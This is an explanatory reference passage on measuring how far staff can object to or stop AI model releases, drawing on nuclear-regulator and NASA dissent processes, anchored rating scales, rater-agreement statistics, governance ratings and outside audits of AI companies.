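Stubben and Welch (2020) found in *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* that companies with more internal reports tended to face fewer lawsuits and smaller fines, so a low reporting rate is not necessarily good news. The companies with more reports may have heard about problems early enough to fix them. Or well-run companies may both encourage reports and break fewer rules, in which case getting more reports would not by itself reduce the fines. The study was about ordinary companies, and AI companies do not yet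 have a comparable record of fines for unsafe releases.

A low count of complaints can be a poor measure of reprisal, as the NRC's experience shows. When officials there asked other departments how many complaints they had received of reprisal for raising concerns or differing views, the answers suggested about five in three years. Yet in the 2015 survey, 20% of staff said they had heard of somebody in the past year who got a negative reaction after raising a differing view. The two figures are not directly comparable, because many people can hear about one incident and a negative reaction may fall well short of reprisal. But the gap is much too wide for five complaints to be reassuring. The NRC's study suggested that victims might expect disbelief, inaction or further punishment if they complained.

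Even the figure of five was uncertain. An employee could complain to the inspector general, the personnel office, a union or an outside agency, and nobody collected the cases in one place. The same complaint could appear several times as offices passed it on, or not at all if somebody filed it under age or sex discrimination. An AI company whose staff can report to managers, lawyers, a compliance team and a hotline would have the same difficulty unless each case kept a single number wherever it went.

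Share upheld is the least suitable of the five measures for disagreements about a permitted launch, because there is no breach to confirm. A company could instead record whether the person who objected got a reasoned answer and whether anything changed.

### How a nuclear inspector objects

At the NRC, an employee who disagrees with a draft can use the non-concurrence process, and one who disagrees with an established position can file a differing professional opinion. The non-concurrence steps below come from a November 2020 directive (NRC, 2020). The agency revised both processes in March 2026.

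1. The employee discusses the disagreement with a supervisor, which is normally a condition for going further.
2. Once the draft is circulating for approval, the employee completes a form with the reasons for objecting and some alternatives. The employee can also ask for a written answer, and for managers to consider publishing the form.
3. A programme manager checks that the employee is eligible and may arrange a meeting with the decision-maker to settle the matter quickly. If they can't agree, the process continues.
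4. The employee's supervisor reads the form and may add comments or join the objection.
5. A senior manager, normally above the person who will sign the document, takes responsibility for the case and appoints a coordinator. If the employee asked for a written answer, the coordinator summarises the issues, lets the employee correct the summary, and then writes an evaluation.
6. The file goes to everyone who has to approve the draft, and people who had already approved it may change their minds.
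7. The senior manager signs the form, after which the agency can issue the document. In rare cases it may issue the document sooner, but the signer must first consult the head of the enforcement office.

Managers may reject a non-concurrence, so it is not a veto, and the employee must still do any work the decision requires. But it is stronger than ordinary advice, because the agency normally has to deal with it before issuing the document. Under the directive, managers are to adjust schedules where necessary and not hold objectors responsible for the delay. A similar rule at the invented AI company would have required the chief executive to answer the safety committee before the launch, though he could still have overridden it.

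Step 5 prevents managers from answering an easier question than the one the employee asked. The directive also requires enough detail for an independent reader to understand the basis for the decision. A rater could apply that test to a written answer without knowing whether the objection was right.

The process is open mainly to people who wrote, contributed to or reviewed the document. Others need management's permission, and contractors cannot use the process at all. At an AI company, the same rule would exclude an engineer who learned of a problem with a model but had no part in its release papers.

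The NRC sometimes publishes the completed forms. In *Non-Concurrence on U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission Response to Request for Legal Interpretation*, Nolan, Bhatt and colleagues (2025) objected to the agency's answer to a legal question about the safety strategy for a new reactor design, the BWRX-300. The signatories, who included senior engineers and a branch chief, all used their own names. Staff must attach the form to any disputed document that goes to the agency's commissioners, who can then read the objection in the objector's own words. OpenAI and Anthropic have published nothing comparable about a model release.

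### Differing professional opinions

An employee who loses a non-concurrence can file a differing professional opinion on the same subject once the agency has issued the document. *Differing Views Program Improvement Project* (Harrison, 2018), an internal NRC review, describes a process with a panel, a decision-maker, and a right of appeal to the executive director for operations, the agency's top staff official. Employees can also file these opinions anonymously, which is impractical for a non-concurrence because so few people work on a given draft.

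Staff rarely use either route. They filed 28 differing professional opinions between 2004 and late 2014, or two to three a year, according to the NRC (2014). Nuclear News' *NRC rolls out changes to Differing Views Program* (2026) puts the total for both processes at about ten cases a year or fewer, at an agency that makes thousands of decisions. Informal discussion may resolve nearly all disagreements, but Harrison concluded that nobody could measure how many it resolves. The people he interviewed widely agreed that the number of formal objections can rise or fall for good or bad reasons, so a change in the number does not show whether the processes work.

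He proposed instead assessing, at the end of each case, how well participants had followed the agency's values. That would measure whether people behaved respectfully, which matters to someone deciding whether to object again. But managers could be courteous throughout and never change a decision.

Speed is easier to measure, and the NRC has been slow. A non-concurrence has historically taken 59 business days, and the agency often missed its target of 135 for a differing professional opinion. The 2026 revision set new targets of 11 to 15 business days for non-concurrences and 11 to 21 for differing professional opinions. Staff now rank each objection by its importance for safety, check whether the agency has already answered it, and work on the case full time. Two trial cases took an average of 7.5 days.

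The invented company had six weeks, or 30 business days, between finishing its model and selling access to it, so a 59-day review at the old pace would have ended long after the launch. A review that met the new targets would have finished in time. Mike King, the NRC's executive director for operations, said that faster reviews would be just as thorough. Two trials are too few to show that, and Congress and the White House had both pressed the agency to become more efficient. Anyone who measures time to reply should also ask the objectors whether the reply addressed their point.

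### Why nuclear staff distrusted the process

In a 1994 survey about differing professional opinions, only 25% of NRC staff found the climate for using the process favourable, while 40% did not. Some wrote that filing a differing opinion was "suicidal to your career". By 2015, about 62% said they would be willing to use one of the two formal processes. Roughly 15% would not, and 82% of those, or about one employee in eight overall, gave fear of negative consequences as the reason. About a third of all staff thought that using the processes damaged a career, and about half did not know.

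Staff who had filed formal objections were much more negative. Government Executive's *Staffers at Nuclear Regulatory Commission Report Backlash After Dissent* (2014) covered a survey of them. Three quarters of those who replied reported poor performance reviews afterwards, 63% felt excluded from work activities, and 25% said supervisors or colleagues had verbally abused them. Only 32% thought the agency had fully considered their views before deciding. The 2018 reprisal study lists several of the same complaints from an earlier survey of objectors, with the percentages blacked out, so the agency probably withheld figures that the press had already published.

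Five months after that article, the NRC wrote on its blog that its assessment had shown the process for differing professional opinions to be sound, and that most staff would be willing to use it. Both accounts can be accurate. Most employees have never filed a formal objection, so they are guessing what would happen if they did, while the objectors were describing what they believed had happened to them. If a company surveys only its workforce as a whole, the objectors' answers will barely affect the results.

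The objectors' answers have weaknesses too, because the objectors were few, they chose whether to reply, and someone who lost an argument may blame a bad review on it. In 2010, the NRC's inspector general, its internal watchdog, checked the claim about reviews against personnel records. In several cases, an employee's rating had fallen immediately after a non-concurrence, but the inspector general could not establish that the objection was the cause.

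An investigator could strengthen that comparison by setting the change in each objector's rating beside the change for colleagues in the same grade and department who hadn't objected. If objectors' ratings fell by half a point on average while their colleagues' stayed level, a general decline in performance would not explain the difference. With only a few objectors a year, the investigator would need to combine several years of cases. The investigator should also look at pay, promotions and departures.

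### Formal dissent at NASA

NASA, the US space agency, sets a high threshold for formal objections. Its *Dissenting Opinion Process*, an older set of training slides, requires a disagreement to have a sound rationale and be important enough for higher management to review. The employee must specifically ask the agency to record and resolve it. The slides exclude disagreements such as "I would not do it that way, but I can live with it."

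NASA's *Formal Dissent and Technical Authority* (2023) describes a process that starts with an ordinary disagreement, which the people involved discuss and document. If that fails, the employee can turn it into a formal dissent. Officials called technical authorities, who specialise in engineering, in safety and mission assurance, or in health and medicine, guide the case. A higher level of management then reviews it and decides. The dissent can go up one level at a time, as far as the agency's Administrator.

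Harrison notes that NASA separates technical authority from authority over programmes. This resembles the separation of management from control that Fama and Jensen describe, because the official who guides an objection is not responsible for delivering the project on time. In the hypothetical AI company, a safety official outside the product department could fill this role by taking the evaluation leader's objection to the chief executive and then to the board.

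Harrison compared the NRC with other organisations and reported that NASA, the US aviation regulator and the US medicines regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had no performance measures for their dissent processes apart from questions in their safety culture surveys. He also found that the FDA had improved its survey results by making differing opinions much more visible. FDA decision-makers who go against a recommendation must also write a memo explaining why.

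### Recording objections with the decision

Surveys and report counts measure whether people speak up, but not whether doing so changes anything. POGO's *Stifling Dissent*, a watchdog group's comparison of US government agencies, found few public cases in which a dissent channel led to change. It distinguishes channels that only make leaders aware of an objection from those that investigate and settle it. A researcher should find out which kind a company has before calculating anything, because a channel that only informs leaders may produce no decision to examine.

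For each important decision, a company can record when staff objected, when it answered in writing, and what it changed. Rosenbacke and colleagues want the company to complete this record before acting on the decision, and to include who supplied the evidence, who decided, and whether anyone could still stop or undo the result. Only an outside supervisor would see the objectors' names, while the public would learn that somebody had objected and what happened next. This protects junior staff better than the NRC's signed forms do, but readers cannot judge the objectors' expertise.

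Suppose an AI company records 40 decisions in a year, and staff object to ten of them (25%) beforehand. The company answers six of the objections (60%) in writing before it acts and two more afterward, and it changes three of the ten decisions (30%). With only ten objections, one more change would raise the last figure to 40%, so a ten-point difference between two years would mean very little.

A high share of objections leading to changes is not necessarily good either. Staff might object only when they are sure to win, or the company might accept trivial requests and refuse serious ones. The record should therefore describe each change, such as a two-week delay, an extra safeguard or a corrected sentence.

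The NRC's form lists five outcomes: the employee now agrees with the document, still objects, still objects but accepts some of the changes, or asks to stop the process, or the agency withdraws the document. These categories are more useful than a simple "accepted or rejected" because they distinguish partial success from defeat.

Two of the agency's other rules would distort a count of objections. If an objector is satisfied and approves the document, the official copy does not show that anyone objected, and only the separate form records the history. A researcher who searched the finished documents would therefore miss the objections that had worked best. An employee can also ask to come off the list of people who must approve a document, and the agency then deletes that person's approval box without recording a non-concurrence. Supervisors are supposed to tell the signer about the disagreement,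 but it is not included in the statistics.

The forms are useful only if people can find them. The NRC inspector general's 2010 *Audit of NRC's Non-Concurrence Process* recommended that the agency find every form staff had submitted, store them all in one place and review them regularly.

In the invented company, such a record would show that before the decision the safety committee asked for a month's delay, and that nothing changed. It would also show whether the chief executive ever gave his reasons in writing. If the evaluation leader had doubts she told nobody about when she signed the test results, the record would contain only her signature, and the company could learn of her doubts only by asking her.

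## How can an anchored score be built and tested?

The published scorecards leave a lot to the rater's judgement. An anchored scale limits that judgement by describing the evidence for each level. Psychologists who study job performance have written such descriptions since the 1960s, and their method needs little change to rate a safety committee.

### Turning incidents into levels

In 1963 Patricia Cain Smith and Lorne Kendall proposed rating employees against examples of behaviour instead of words such as "good" or "average". This kind of scale is called a behaviourally anchored rating scale. Sprecher (1965) applied the idea to engineers in *Clarifying Anchored Rating Scales Based on Performance Incidents*.

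People who know the job start by writing down incidents they have seen, good and bad. Researchers sort these into a few qualities, such as dealing with colleagues. A second group, without seeing how the researchers sorted the incidents, decides which quality each one illustrates and how good an example it is. This step is called retranslation because it resembles checking a translation by having someone else translate it back. Researchers discard any incident that members of the second group assign to different qualities or rate very differently, and use the rest as anchors.

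For an AI company, one incident might be "The safety committee refused to approve a launch, and the chief executive launched the model nine days later." Some readers would take this as evidence of the committee's power to stop a launch, and others as evidence of how easily the chief executive can overrule the committee, so it would be a poor anchor for either. Researchers could instead write one incident about how long the refusal delayed the launch and another about what the chief executive had to do to overrule the committee.

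The evidence for such scales is fairly good, but most of it comes from assessing individual people. *Exploring Methods for Developing Behaviorally Anchored Rating Scales* (Kell, Martin-Raugh and colleagues, 2017) reports that using them in job interviews with fixed questions is associated with more reliable scores, better predictions and less bias. It also reports that they take a lot of time and money to build. That is a drawback when there are only a handful of companies to rate.

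Moving a scale to a new setting can cancel some of its advantages. *A View of What Can Happen When Behavioral Expectation Scales are Developed* compared a borrowed Smith and Kendall scale with a simpler numbered one. Raters who used the borrowed scale agreed with each other slightly more and felt more confident, but they were also more lenient and worse at telling strong performers from weak ones. The study suggests this was because the raters had not helped to write the scale and because some anchors may not have fitted the new setting. Similarly, an anchor that mentions a "safety committee" would not fit a company that gives the job to a single officer, so anchors for AI companies should describe powers rather than titles.

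### Four requirements for an answer

Rosenbacke and colleagues want AI companies to answer the question "who can say no?" in public, and they list four things that an answer must contain:

1. A named person with defined authority, whom others can ask afterwards why he or she made the decision. A committee or job title is not enough.
2. The date when the arrangement came into force, or when it will.
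3. A number that somebody else could measure, such as how many decisions staff challenged or how long checking took.
4. A stop that somebody has used, or tested under independent observation, or an honest statement that neither has happened.

They count a reply that lacks any of the four as a non-answer and want it published as one, with the laboratory named. OpenAI's public account of withholding GPT-6.1 Astra would count as a non-answer because it doesn't identify who made the decision.

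The requirements make vague answers easy to spot, but they don't test whether an arrangement is any good. Suppose a company named its chief executive and said that this person alone had approved all 14 releases since 2023, and that nobody had ever used or tested a stop. The answer would contain all four elements, but it would describe a company with no check on its chief executive. Researchers therefore also need a scale for rating the arrangement that a complete answer describes.

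Three of the four authors disclose that they work on tools for reviewing such decisions, so they may gain if companies adopt their proposals. They also acknowledge that the governance theories they cite do not establish that the proposals will work.

### An illustrative scale

The scale below is this reference's own illustration, with six items that each have levels from 0 to 4. Nobody has put it through retranslation or tried it on a real company, so the exact wording matters less than how it is built.

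Each item covers a single power or duty. Wang and colleagues combined two when they scored whether companies had empowered their trust and safety teams. A company passed if it identified such a team and showed that the team had enough resources, the authority to address risks, or both. A company could therefore pass with a well-funded team that had no authority.

The first full item is the power to stop a release. Raters score the strongest power held by any person or body whose job is to review safety. They leave out the chief executive and the full board, who can halt almost anything, because counting them would give almost every company the same high score.

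| Level | Power to stop: on paper | Power to stop: in practice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The safety body can at most advise | Launches went ahead on schedule after it refused |
| 1 | It can delay a release for up to a week | A refusal or realistic drill held up a release for up to a week |
| 2 | It can delay a release for longer, up to a fixed limit | A refusal or drill held one up for more than a week |
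| 3 | It can stop a release with no time limit | A refusal or drill held until the safety body lifted it or somebody formally overrode it |
| 4 | It can also stop internal deployment and withdraw a model already in use | As level 3, and it has also stopped internal deployment or withdrawn a model |

The one-week limit is arbitrary, but two raters will at least apply it the same way. Advice scores 0 on this item, even though it can be influential, because the next item measures whether anyone has to respond to it.

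| Level | Duty to answer: on paper | Duty to answer: in practice, over the past year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No rule requires a reply to an objection | Fewer than half of objections got a reply |
| 1 | The company must acknowledge the objection | At least half got a reply, but fewer than half got reasons |
| 2 | It must give reasons, but may do so after the release | At least half got reasons |
| 3 | It must give written reasons before the release | At least 90% got written reasons before the release |
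| 4 | The objector may also correct the company's summary of the objection and appeal to somebody who did not make the decision | As level 3, and an outside reader found that the answers addressed the objections |

The right to correct the summary comes from the nuclear regulator's procedure. If nobody objected during the year, or if the safety body never refused a launch and nobody ran a drill, the practice score is "not known".

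The other four items would need the same treatment. Their lowest and highest levels might be:

| Item | Level 0 | Level 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified decider | Nobody outside can tell who approves releases | A named person, in the role since a stated date, signs each approval |
| Limits on override | Executives may overrule the safety body without giving reasons | Only a body outside management may overrule it, and the company publishes each case |
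| Protected objection before the decision | Staff have no safe way to object before a release | Any employee may object in time, anonymously and with protection, even if the release breaks no rule |
| Evidence of use | Nobody has used or tested these powers | An outside observer watched a test in the past year, and the company publishes how many decisions staff challenged, changed and stopped |

Raters will find some cases hard to score even with written levels. Under version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, so it would score 0 on paper for the power to stop. Published descriptions of the board's Safety and Security Committee differ. If the committee only oversees management's decisions, it also scores 0, but if it can reject a release, it scores at least 3. Raters should record which body they scored and which sentence they relied on,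 so that a reader who disagrees with a score can see what it was based on.

### Paper and practice at an invented company

Sociologists who study organisations call it "decoupling" when an organisation adopts a structure that looks legitimate but carries on as before. Rosenbacke and colleagues give two examples: a committee with no influence and a binding policy that people routinely bypass. A single score that mixed documents with conduct would hide the gap between them, so raters need to score each item twice, once for what the documents say and once for what people do.

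Larch is an invented AI company with an impressive safety framework. The scores below show what raters might find.

| Item | Paper | Practice | Evidence for the practice score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified decider | 4 | 4 | Signed approvals, which an outside researcher has seen |
| Power to stop | 3 | 0 | Sworn testimony from a former member of the safety committee |
| Limits on override | 3 | Not known | None |
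| Protected objection before the decision | 4 | 3 | Staff survey by an outside researcher |
| Duty to answer | 4 | 3 | Company statement |
| Evidence of use | 3 | Not known | None |

The former committee member testified that the committee had twice refused a launch. Product managers treated the refusals as advice and launched on schedule. They never asked anyone to override the committee, so nobody knows whether Larch would have followed its rules on overrides.

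Larch averages 21/6 = 3.5 on paper across six items, but only four of them have known practice scores, so the comparison is limited to those four. They average 15/4 = 3.75 on paper and 10/4 = 2.5 in practice, a gap of 1.25. The power to stop accounts for three of the five points lost between paper and practice.

The last column should be kept separate from the score. If raters lowered a 4 to a 3 because their source was anonymous, nobody could tell it apart from a well-documented 3. Raters should also note who benefits from a claim. Larch benefits from saying that it answers objections promptly, so that statement is weaker evidence than an admission of delays would have been.

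### What to do with unknowns

Raters could treat Larch's two unknown practice scores in three ways. They could count them as 0, as the published scorecards do with missing information, which gives Larch a practice average of 10/6 = 1.67. They could leave them out, which gives 10/4 = 2.5. Or they could report a range, from 1.67 if both unknowns are 0 to 18/6 = 3.0 if both are 4.

How raters treat unknowns can change which company ranks first. Suppose a rival, Rowan, has well-documented practice scores of 2, 2, 2, 3, 2 and 2, for an average of 2.17. Rowan ranks above Larch if unknowns count as 0 and below it if raters leave them out. The range shows that there isn't enough evidence to tell which company has the higher average.

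Reporting a range can make a company look worse for being honest. If Larch admitted that nobody had ever used or tested its powers, its score for evidence of use would become a known 0, and the top of its range would fall from 3.0 to 2.33 while the bottom stayed at 1.67. Readers who rank companies by the bottom of the range are in effect counting unknowns as 0 again, but they can also see how much of a low score is due to undisclosed information.

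### When an average misleads

Larch's safety committee could not delay a launch for even a day, while Rowan's could delay one for more than a week. Yet if both of Larch's unknown scores turned out to be 4, Larch would average 3.0 in practice against Rowan's 2.17 and look clearly better governed. An average lets good record-keeping make up for the lack of power to stop a launch.

Taking the lowest of the six scores avoids this. Rowan's minimum is 2, and Larch's is 0 whatever the two unknowns turn out to be. The four requirements of Rosenbacke and colleagues work the same way, since an answer fails if any one element is missing.

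The minimum has its own faults. A company could improve five of the six items without changing its result. The minimum is also very sensitive to mistakes, because an error in any one item can lower the result. If raters had a 10% chance of scoring each item too low, independently of the others, the chance of at least one such error among the six items would be 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47%.

A minimum therefore suits only items that nothing else can replace, and the power to stop is the clearest example. A maximum suits arrangements that can substitute for each other. Stelling and colleagues mostly use weighted averages, but for some criteria they take the higher of two scores, so a company can earn full marks for thorough outside evaluations even if it does none of its own. For Larch, the most informative result would be all six pairs of scores, with a warning beside any company whose safety body scores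 0 for the power to stop in practice.

### Do two raters agree?

Before anyone relies on the scores, at least two people should rate the same evidence without discussing it. The simplest check is the share of their scores that match, but some would match by chance. Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, corrects for this. Weighted kappa also treats a disagreement between 1 and 3 as worse than one between 1 and 2, so it better suits a scale with ordered levels.

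Suppose two raters each score six items at five companies, giving 30 pairs of scores. To keep the table small, assume every score is 1, 2 or 3.

| | Second rater: 1 | Second rater: 2 | Second rater: 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First rater: 1 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 10 |
| First rater: 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 10 |
| First rater: 3 | 0 | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

The raters agree on 8 + 6 + 8 = 22 pairs, or 73%. The other eight are one level apart, so the weighted disagreement is 8 × 1 = 8.

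To find how much disagreement chance would produce, multiply each cell's row total by its column total and divide by 30. Every cell comes to 10 × 10 / 30 = 3.33. Four cells are one level apart and contribute 4 × 3.33 = 13.3. Two cells are two levels apart, so they count double and contribute 2 × 3.33 × 2 = 13.3. The total is 26.7, and

weighted kappa = 1 − 8/26.7 = 0.70,

where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance.

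If all eight disagreements had been between 1 and 3, the raters would still have agreed on 73% of pairs, but weighted kappa would have fallen to 1 − 16/26.7 = 0.40. Weighted kappa also depends on the weights chosen. Many researchers square the distance between levels, which would raise the result for the original table from 0.70 to 0.80. Researchers should therefore choose the weights before they see the scores.

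Wang and colleagues had two people score everything independently before discussing the scores. The two agreed on 363 of 480 yes-or-no scores, or 75.6%, which Wang and colleagues call substantial. If each scorer gave a 1 about 53% of the time, the average in the final results, they would have agreed on about half the scores by chance. Kappa would then be roughly 0.51, which is respectable for such vague commitments but weaker agreement than 75.6% suggests.

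Kappa can also be too low when nearly all companies get the same score. If two raters each give 29 zeros and a single 1, but give the 1 to different companies, they agree on 28 of 30 scores, or 93%. Yet kappa is slightly below 0, because chance alone would produce almost 94% agreement. This could easily happen with an item such as independent tests of a stop, if hardly any company runs them. Publishing the full table of scores lets readers see which problem is present.

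### Calibrating raters with vignettes

Two raters can understand a company in the same way and still give different scores because one is stricter. Researchers have tried to prevent this by making survey questions more concrete, but *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research* (King, Murray and colleagues, 2003) reports "uneven success". As an alternative, the paper proposes measuring each person's strictness and correcting for it. People use the same scale to rate themselves and invented people described in short stories, called anchoring vignettes. Everyone reads the same stories, so King and colleagues reason that if the ratings of a story differ, people must be using the scale differently.

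A researcher could write three vignettes about staff who object to a launch, one treated badly, one with mixed results and one treated well. Suppose an employee at one AI company rates the vignettes 1, 2 and 3 and her own company 2. An employee at another company rates them 2, 3 and 4 and his own company 3. Both employees place their own company level with the middle vignette, even though his rating is a point higher. The simplest correction is to replace each company's rating with its position relative to the vignettes, which gives the two companies the same score.

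Vignettes are most useful for surveys of employees, who usually know only their own company. Kappa can't measure agreement between employees of different companies, because they don't rate the same thing. But the vignette correction assumes that people judge their own employer as strictly as an invented one. Loyal employees might see the faults in the story and excuse the same faults at work, and the vignettes would not detect that leniency.

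### What happened to corporate governance ratings

Scores can be reliable without being useful, as investors learned from earlier corporate governance ratings. Several firms sold these ratings after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, and some claimed that their ratings could have warned investors about Enron. Daines, Gow and Larcker (2008) tested four of these ratings in a working paper, *Rating the Ratings*, comparing American companies' ratings at the end of 2005 with what happened to the companies afterwards.

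The four ratings hardly agreed. The correlation between the ratings from Institutional Shareholder Services (ISS) and GovernanceMetrics International (GMI) was 0.48, but for the other five pairs it was between −0.01 and 0.08. Low correlations are less surprising for the Audit Integrity rating, which focused on accounting, but the other three were all meant to measure the quality of governance.

The ratings predicted little. GMI's rating seemed to do best at predicting one outcome, whether a company would later restate its accounts (correct figures it had already published). The table shows what happened when Daines and colleagues added this rating to a model that used only ordinary financial data, for 1,489 companies of which 108 restated.

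| | Financial data only | With GMI's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Companies flagged as likely to restate | 98 | 240 |
| Flagged companies that did restate | 11 | 28 |
| Flagged companies that did not | 87 | 212 |
| Restating companies missed | 97 | 80 |
| All companies classified correctly | 88% | 80% |

With the rating, the model found 17 more of the companies that restated, mainly because it flagged many more companies. A flag was right 11% of the time without the rating and 12% with it. Predicting that no company would restate would have classified about 93% of companies correctly. Daines and colleagues note that this comparison treats a missed restatement and a false alarm as equally bad, whereas an investor may care more about the missed restatement. Missing a dangerous AI release may likewise matter more than a false alarm.

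The best-known rating, from ISS, had virtually no predictive value. ISS said it had run more than 4,000 statistical tests to build the rating and had weighted 64 variables by how closely they matched companies' risk and past performance. With 4,000 tests at the usual 5% threshold, about 200 would look significant even if governance had no effect. Daines and colleagues warn that weights fitted to past results are very unlikely to predict future ones. ISS also advised shareholders how to vote, but its advice was only weakly related to its own ratings.

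Audit Integrity's rating was a partial exception. The tenth of companies it rated worst later earned about 0.86% a month less than expected for their risk. The rating relied mostly on companies' financial statements, which record some of what the companies did, while the other ratings looked mostly at boards, pay and takeover defences. This is only a weak reason to expect practice scores to be more useful than paper scores at AI companies too, because the evidence comes from a single rating in another field.

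In the published version of the study, Daines, Gow and Larcker (2010) concluded that the ratings did not give shareholders useful information. In February 2010, RiskMetrics, which by then owned ISS, dropped its single score. It instead rated companies in four categories, with no overall score, according to Kellogg Insight's *Rating the Raters of Corporate Governance* (2010). RiskMetrics also stopped giving extra credit to companies whose directors had taken ISS courses. A former head of a corporate governance association called the study the "straw that broke the camel's back". Kellogg Insight belongs to the business school where Gow then worked, so it had a reason to emphasise the study's influence.

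Later evidence is more favorable to ISS. Guest and Nerino (2019) found that share prices fell by 1.14% over three days when ISS downgraded a company, and they argue that the ratings do contain independent information about governance. Investors evidently paid attention to the downgrades, but that doesn't show that downgraded companies went on to have more restatements or lawsuits, which the ratings were supposed to predict.

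### A test for AI companies

A similar test for AI companies would have to begin before the outcomes are known. Researchers would publish their items, levels, weights and rules for unknowns, score each company on a fixed date, and wait a year or more. People who had not seen the scores would then record what happened.

Catastrophes are too rare to serve as the outcome, so researchers would need to measure more frequent events. One measure is the share of the safety body's objections that change the launch date or the safeguards. A high score for the power to stop ought to predict a high share. Another is how often the company breaks its own framework, for example by missing a deadline for an evaluation. A third is how long the company takes to understand a warning, such as the traffic that OpenAI's engineers noticed in May 2026. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest recording this interval for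 its own sake.

Counting reported incidents would penalise companies that look for them, as Anthropic did when it searched its evaluation transcripts. Researchers would need incidents that outsiders can detect without the company's help, or an equally thorough search at every company. They should also adjust for the number of releases, since a company that launches more models has more chances for an incident.

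The small number of companies limits what any such test can show. Five companies can be ranked in 120 orders. If the scores were unrelated to outcomes, they would still have a 1 in 120 chance of predicting the exact order, and a 5 in 120 chance, about 4%, of predicting it with at most one neighbouring pair swapped. Anything less accurate could easily be luck. Studying 60 releases from the five companies would help less than it seems, because releases from the same company share the same rules and executives.

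Researchers could learn more from changes within companies. If one company gave its safety committee the power to stop a release, researchers could compare how often objections changed its launches before and after, using companies that did not make the change to account for industry trends. They could also test whether practice scores predict outcomes better than paper scores, as Cukierman and colleagues' results for developing countries would suggest. If so, raters could spend less time on documents.

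A score that passed the test might not stay valid once companies cared about the result. Daines and colleagues cite anecdotal evidence that managers changed their practices to raise their governance ratings, and a survey in which directors named ISS as the third most important influence on their boards. Practice scores are harder than paper scores to raise without changing conduct, but an AI company could still stage an easy drill or log trivial objections it was happy to accept. Researchers would therefore have to repeat the test after companies started responding to the scores.

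## Who can check a company's account of its own decisions?

A practice score depends on evidence such as signed approvals, records of objections and the results of drills, and the company holds nearly all of it. Someone other than the decision-makers has to inspect that evidence before outsiders can rely on it. The table compares four kinds of checker.

| | What they may see | Who pays them | Whom they report to | Can they stop anything? |
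|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internal auditors | In principle everything, including staff and records | The company | The board | No, though the board can |
| External reviewers | What the company agrees to show them | Usually the company | The company, and sometimes the public | No |
| Embedded evaluators (METR at Anthropic) | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see | Donors; AI companies supply model access and usage credits | The public, after limited redactions | No |
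| Public supervisors, as in banking | What the law allows, from inside the bank | The state, or a levy on banks | The state | Yes, up to withdrawing a licence |

### Internal audit

An internal audit department examines a company's controls and reports to the board, so it does not depend on the managers it examines. Listed companies and financial firms normally have one. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) found little evidence that AI developers get this kind of check on their governance, although outside specialists do test their models.

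In 2022, such a department could have told OpenAI's directors which GPT-4 enhancements the joint safety board had approved, so they would not have had to rely on Sam Altman's account.

Gomez and colleagues distinguish audits of models, of the systems around them (such as security and monitoring), and of governance. A governance audit checks who has the authority to make decisions, how concerns reach senior people, and whether the right people decide with the right information. It costs the least of the three, and its findings stay current the longest because companies reassign authority less often than they change models. But a company can have good governance on paper and still do bad technical work. Before its 2017 data breach, the credit-reporting company Equifax had risk registers and incident policies, yet it left known security flaws unpatched.

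An auditor can learn what a company intends from its organisation charts and board minutes, but needs interviews, incident records and internal messages to find out what people do. Gomez and colleagues rate this second group of material as medium to high in sensitivity, partly because it can reveal how staff get round the controls. A company therefore has a security reason to withhold the best evidence about who really decides, and may also want to avoid embarrassment. If it withholds that evidence, the auditor should offer only limited assurance and explain why.

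Employees who audit their own company know it well and can work with its confidential information, but outsiders may not trust a company to review itself. An outside firm looks more independent, but the company has to share sensitive information with it, and the firm may also sell the company consulting services. Gomez and colleagues prefer a chief audit executive inside the company who brings in specialists for particular reviews, though the company still pays everyone involved.

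Timing is a bigger problem for release decisions. Most industries audit high-risk areas once a year, but major AI models come out about every 110 days, so a yearly audit would cover about three releases, most of them long past. A rapid review takes six to eight weeks, at least as long as the invented company had before its launch. An audit could show afterwards that the chief executive had overridden the safety committee, but it would rarely finish in time to change the launch.

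### Outside reviewers and redacted evidence

Outside reviewers have contradicted a company in public. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks from automated AI research. METR objected, among other things, that Anthropic drew on a survey about model use that provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of its sample size and the framing of its questions. METR could not make Anthropic act on this opinion.

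METR relies on donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. METR discloses on its *Featured Research* page that companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have given it access and tokens, the units companies use to meter model usage. It could not do this work without their cooperation, so it has some reason to stay on good terms with them.

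A reviewer may see a lot of evidence that it cannot show to anyone else. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR could assure readers that, apart from exceptions noted in the report, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. In November, METR published an assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models, but could not give the same assurance. It had spent 11 weeks with data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and had interviewed staff. It estimated that progress was about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. But Anthropic had the right to censor non-public information and removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto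 freno a la IA* (2026) reports. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement more than METR would like.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, replied that explaining what drove the speed-up would help other developers go faster. He accepted that "we redacted a lot" and that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). His argument justifies keeping the evidence from rivals, but a second reviewer bound by confidentiality could still check METR's reasoning. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) similarly recommends giving summaries to the public and sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties.

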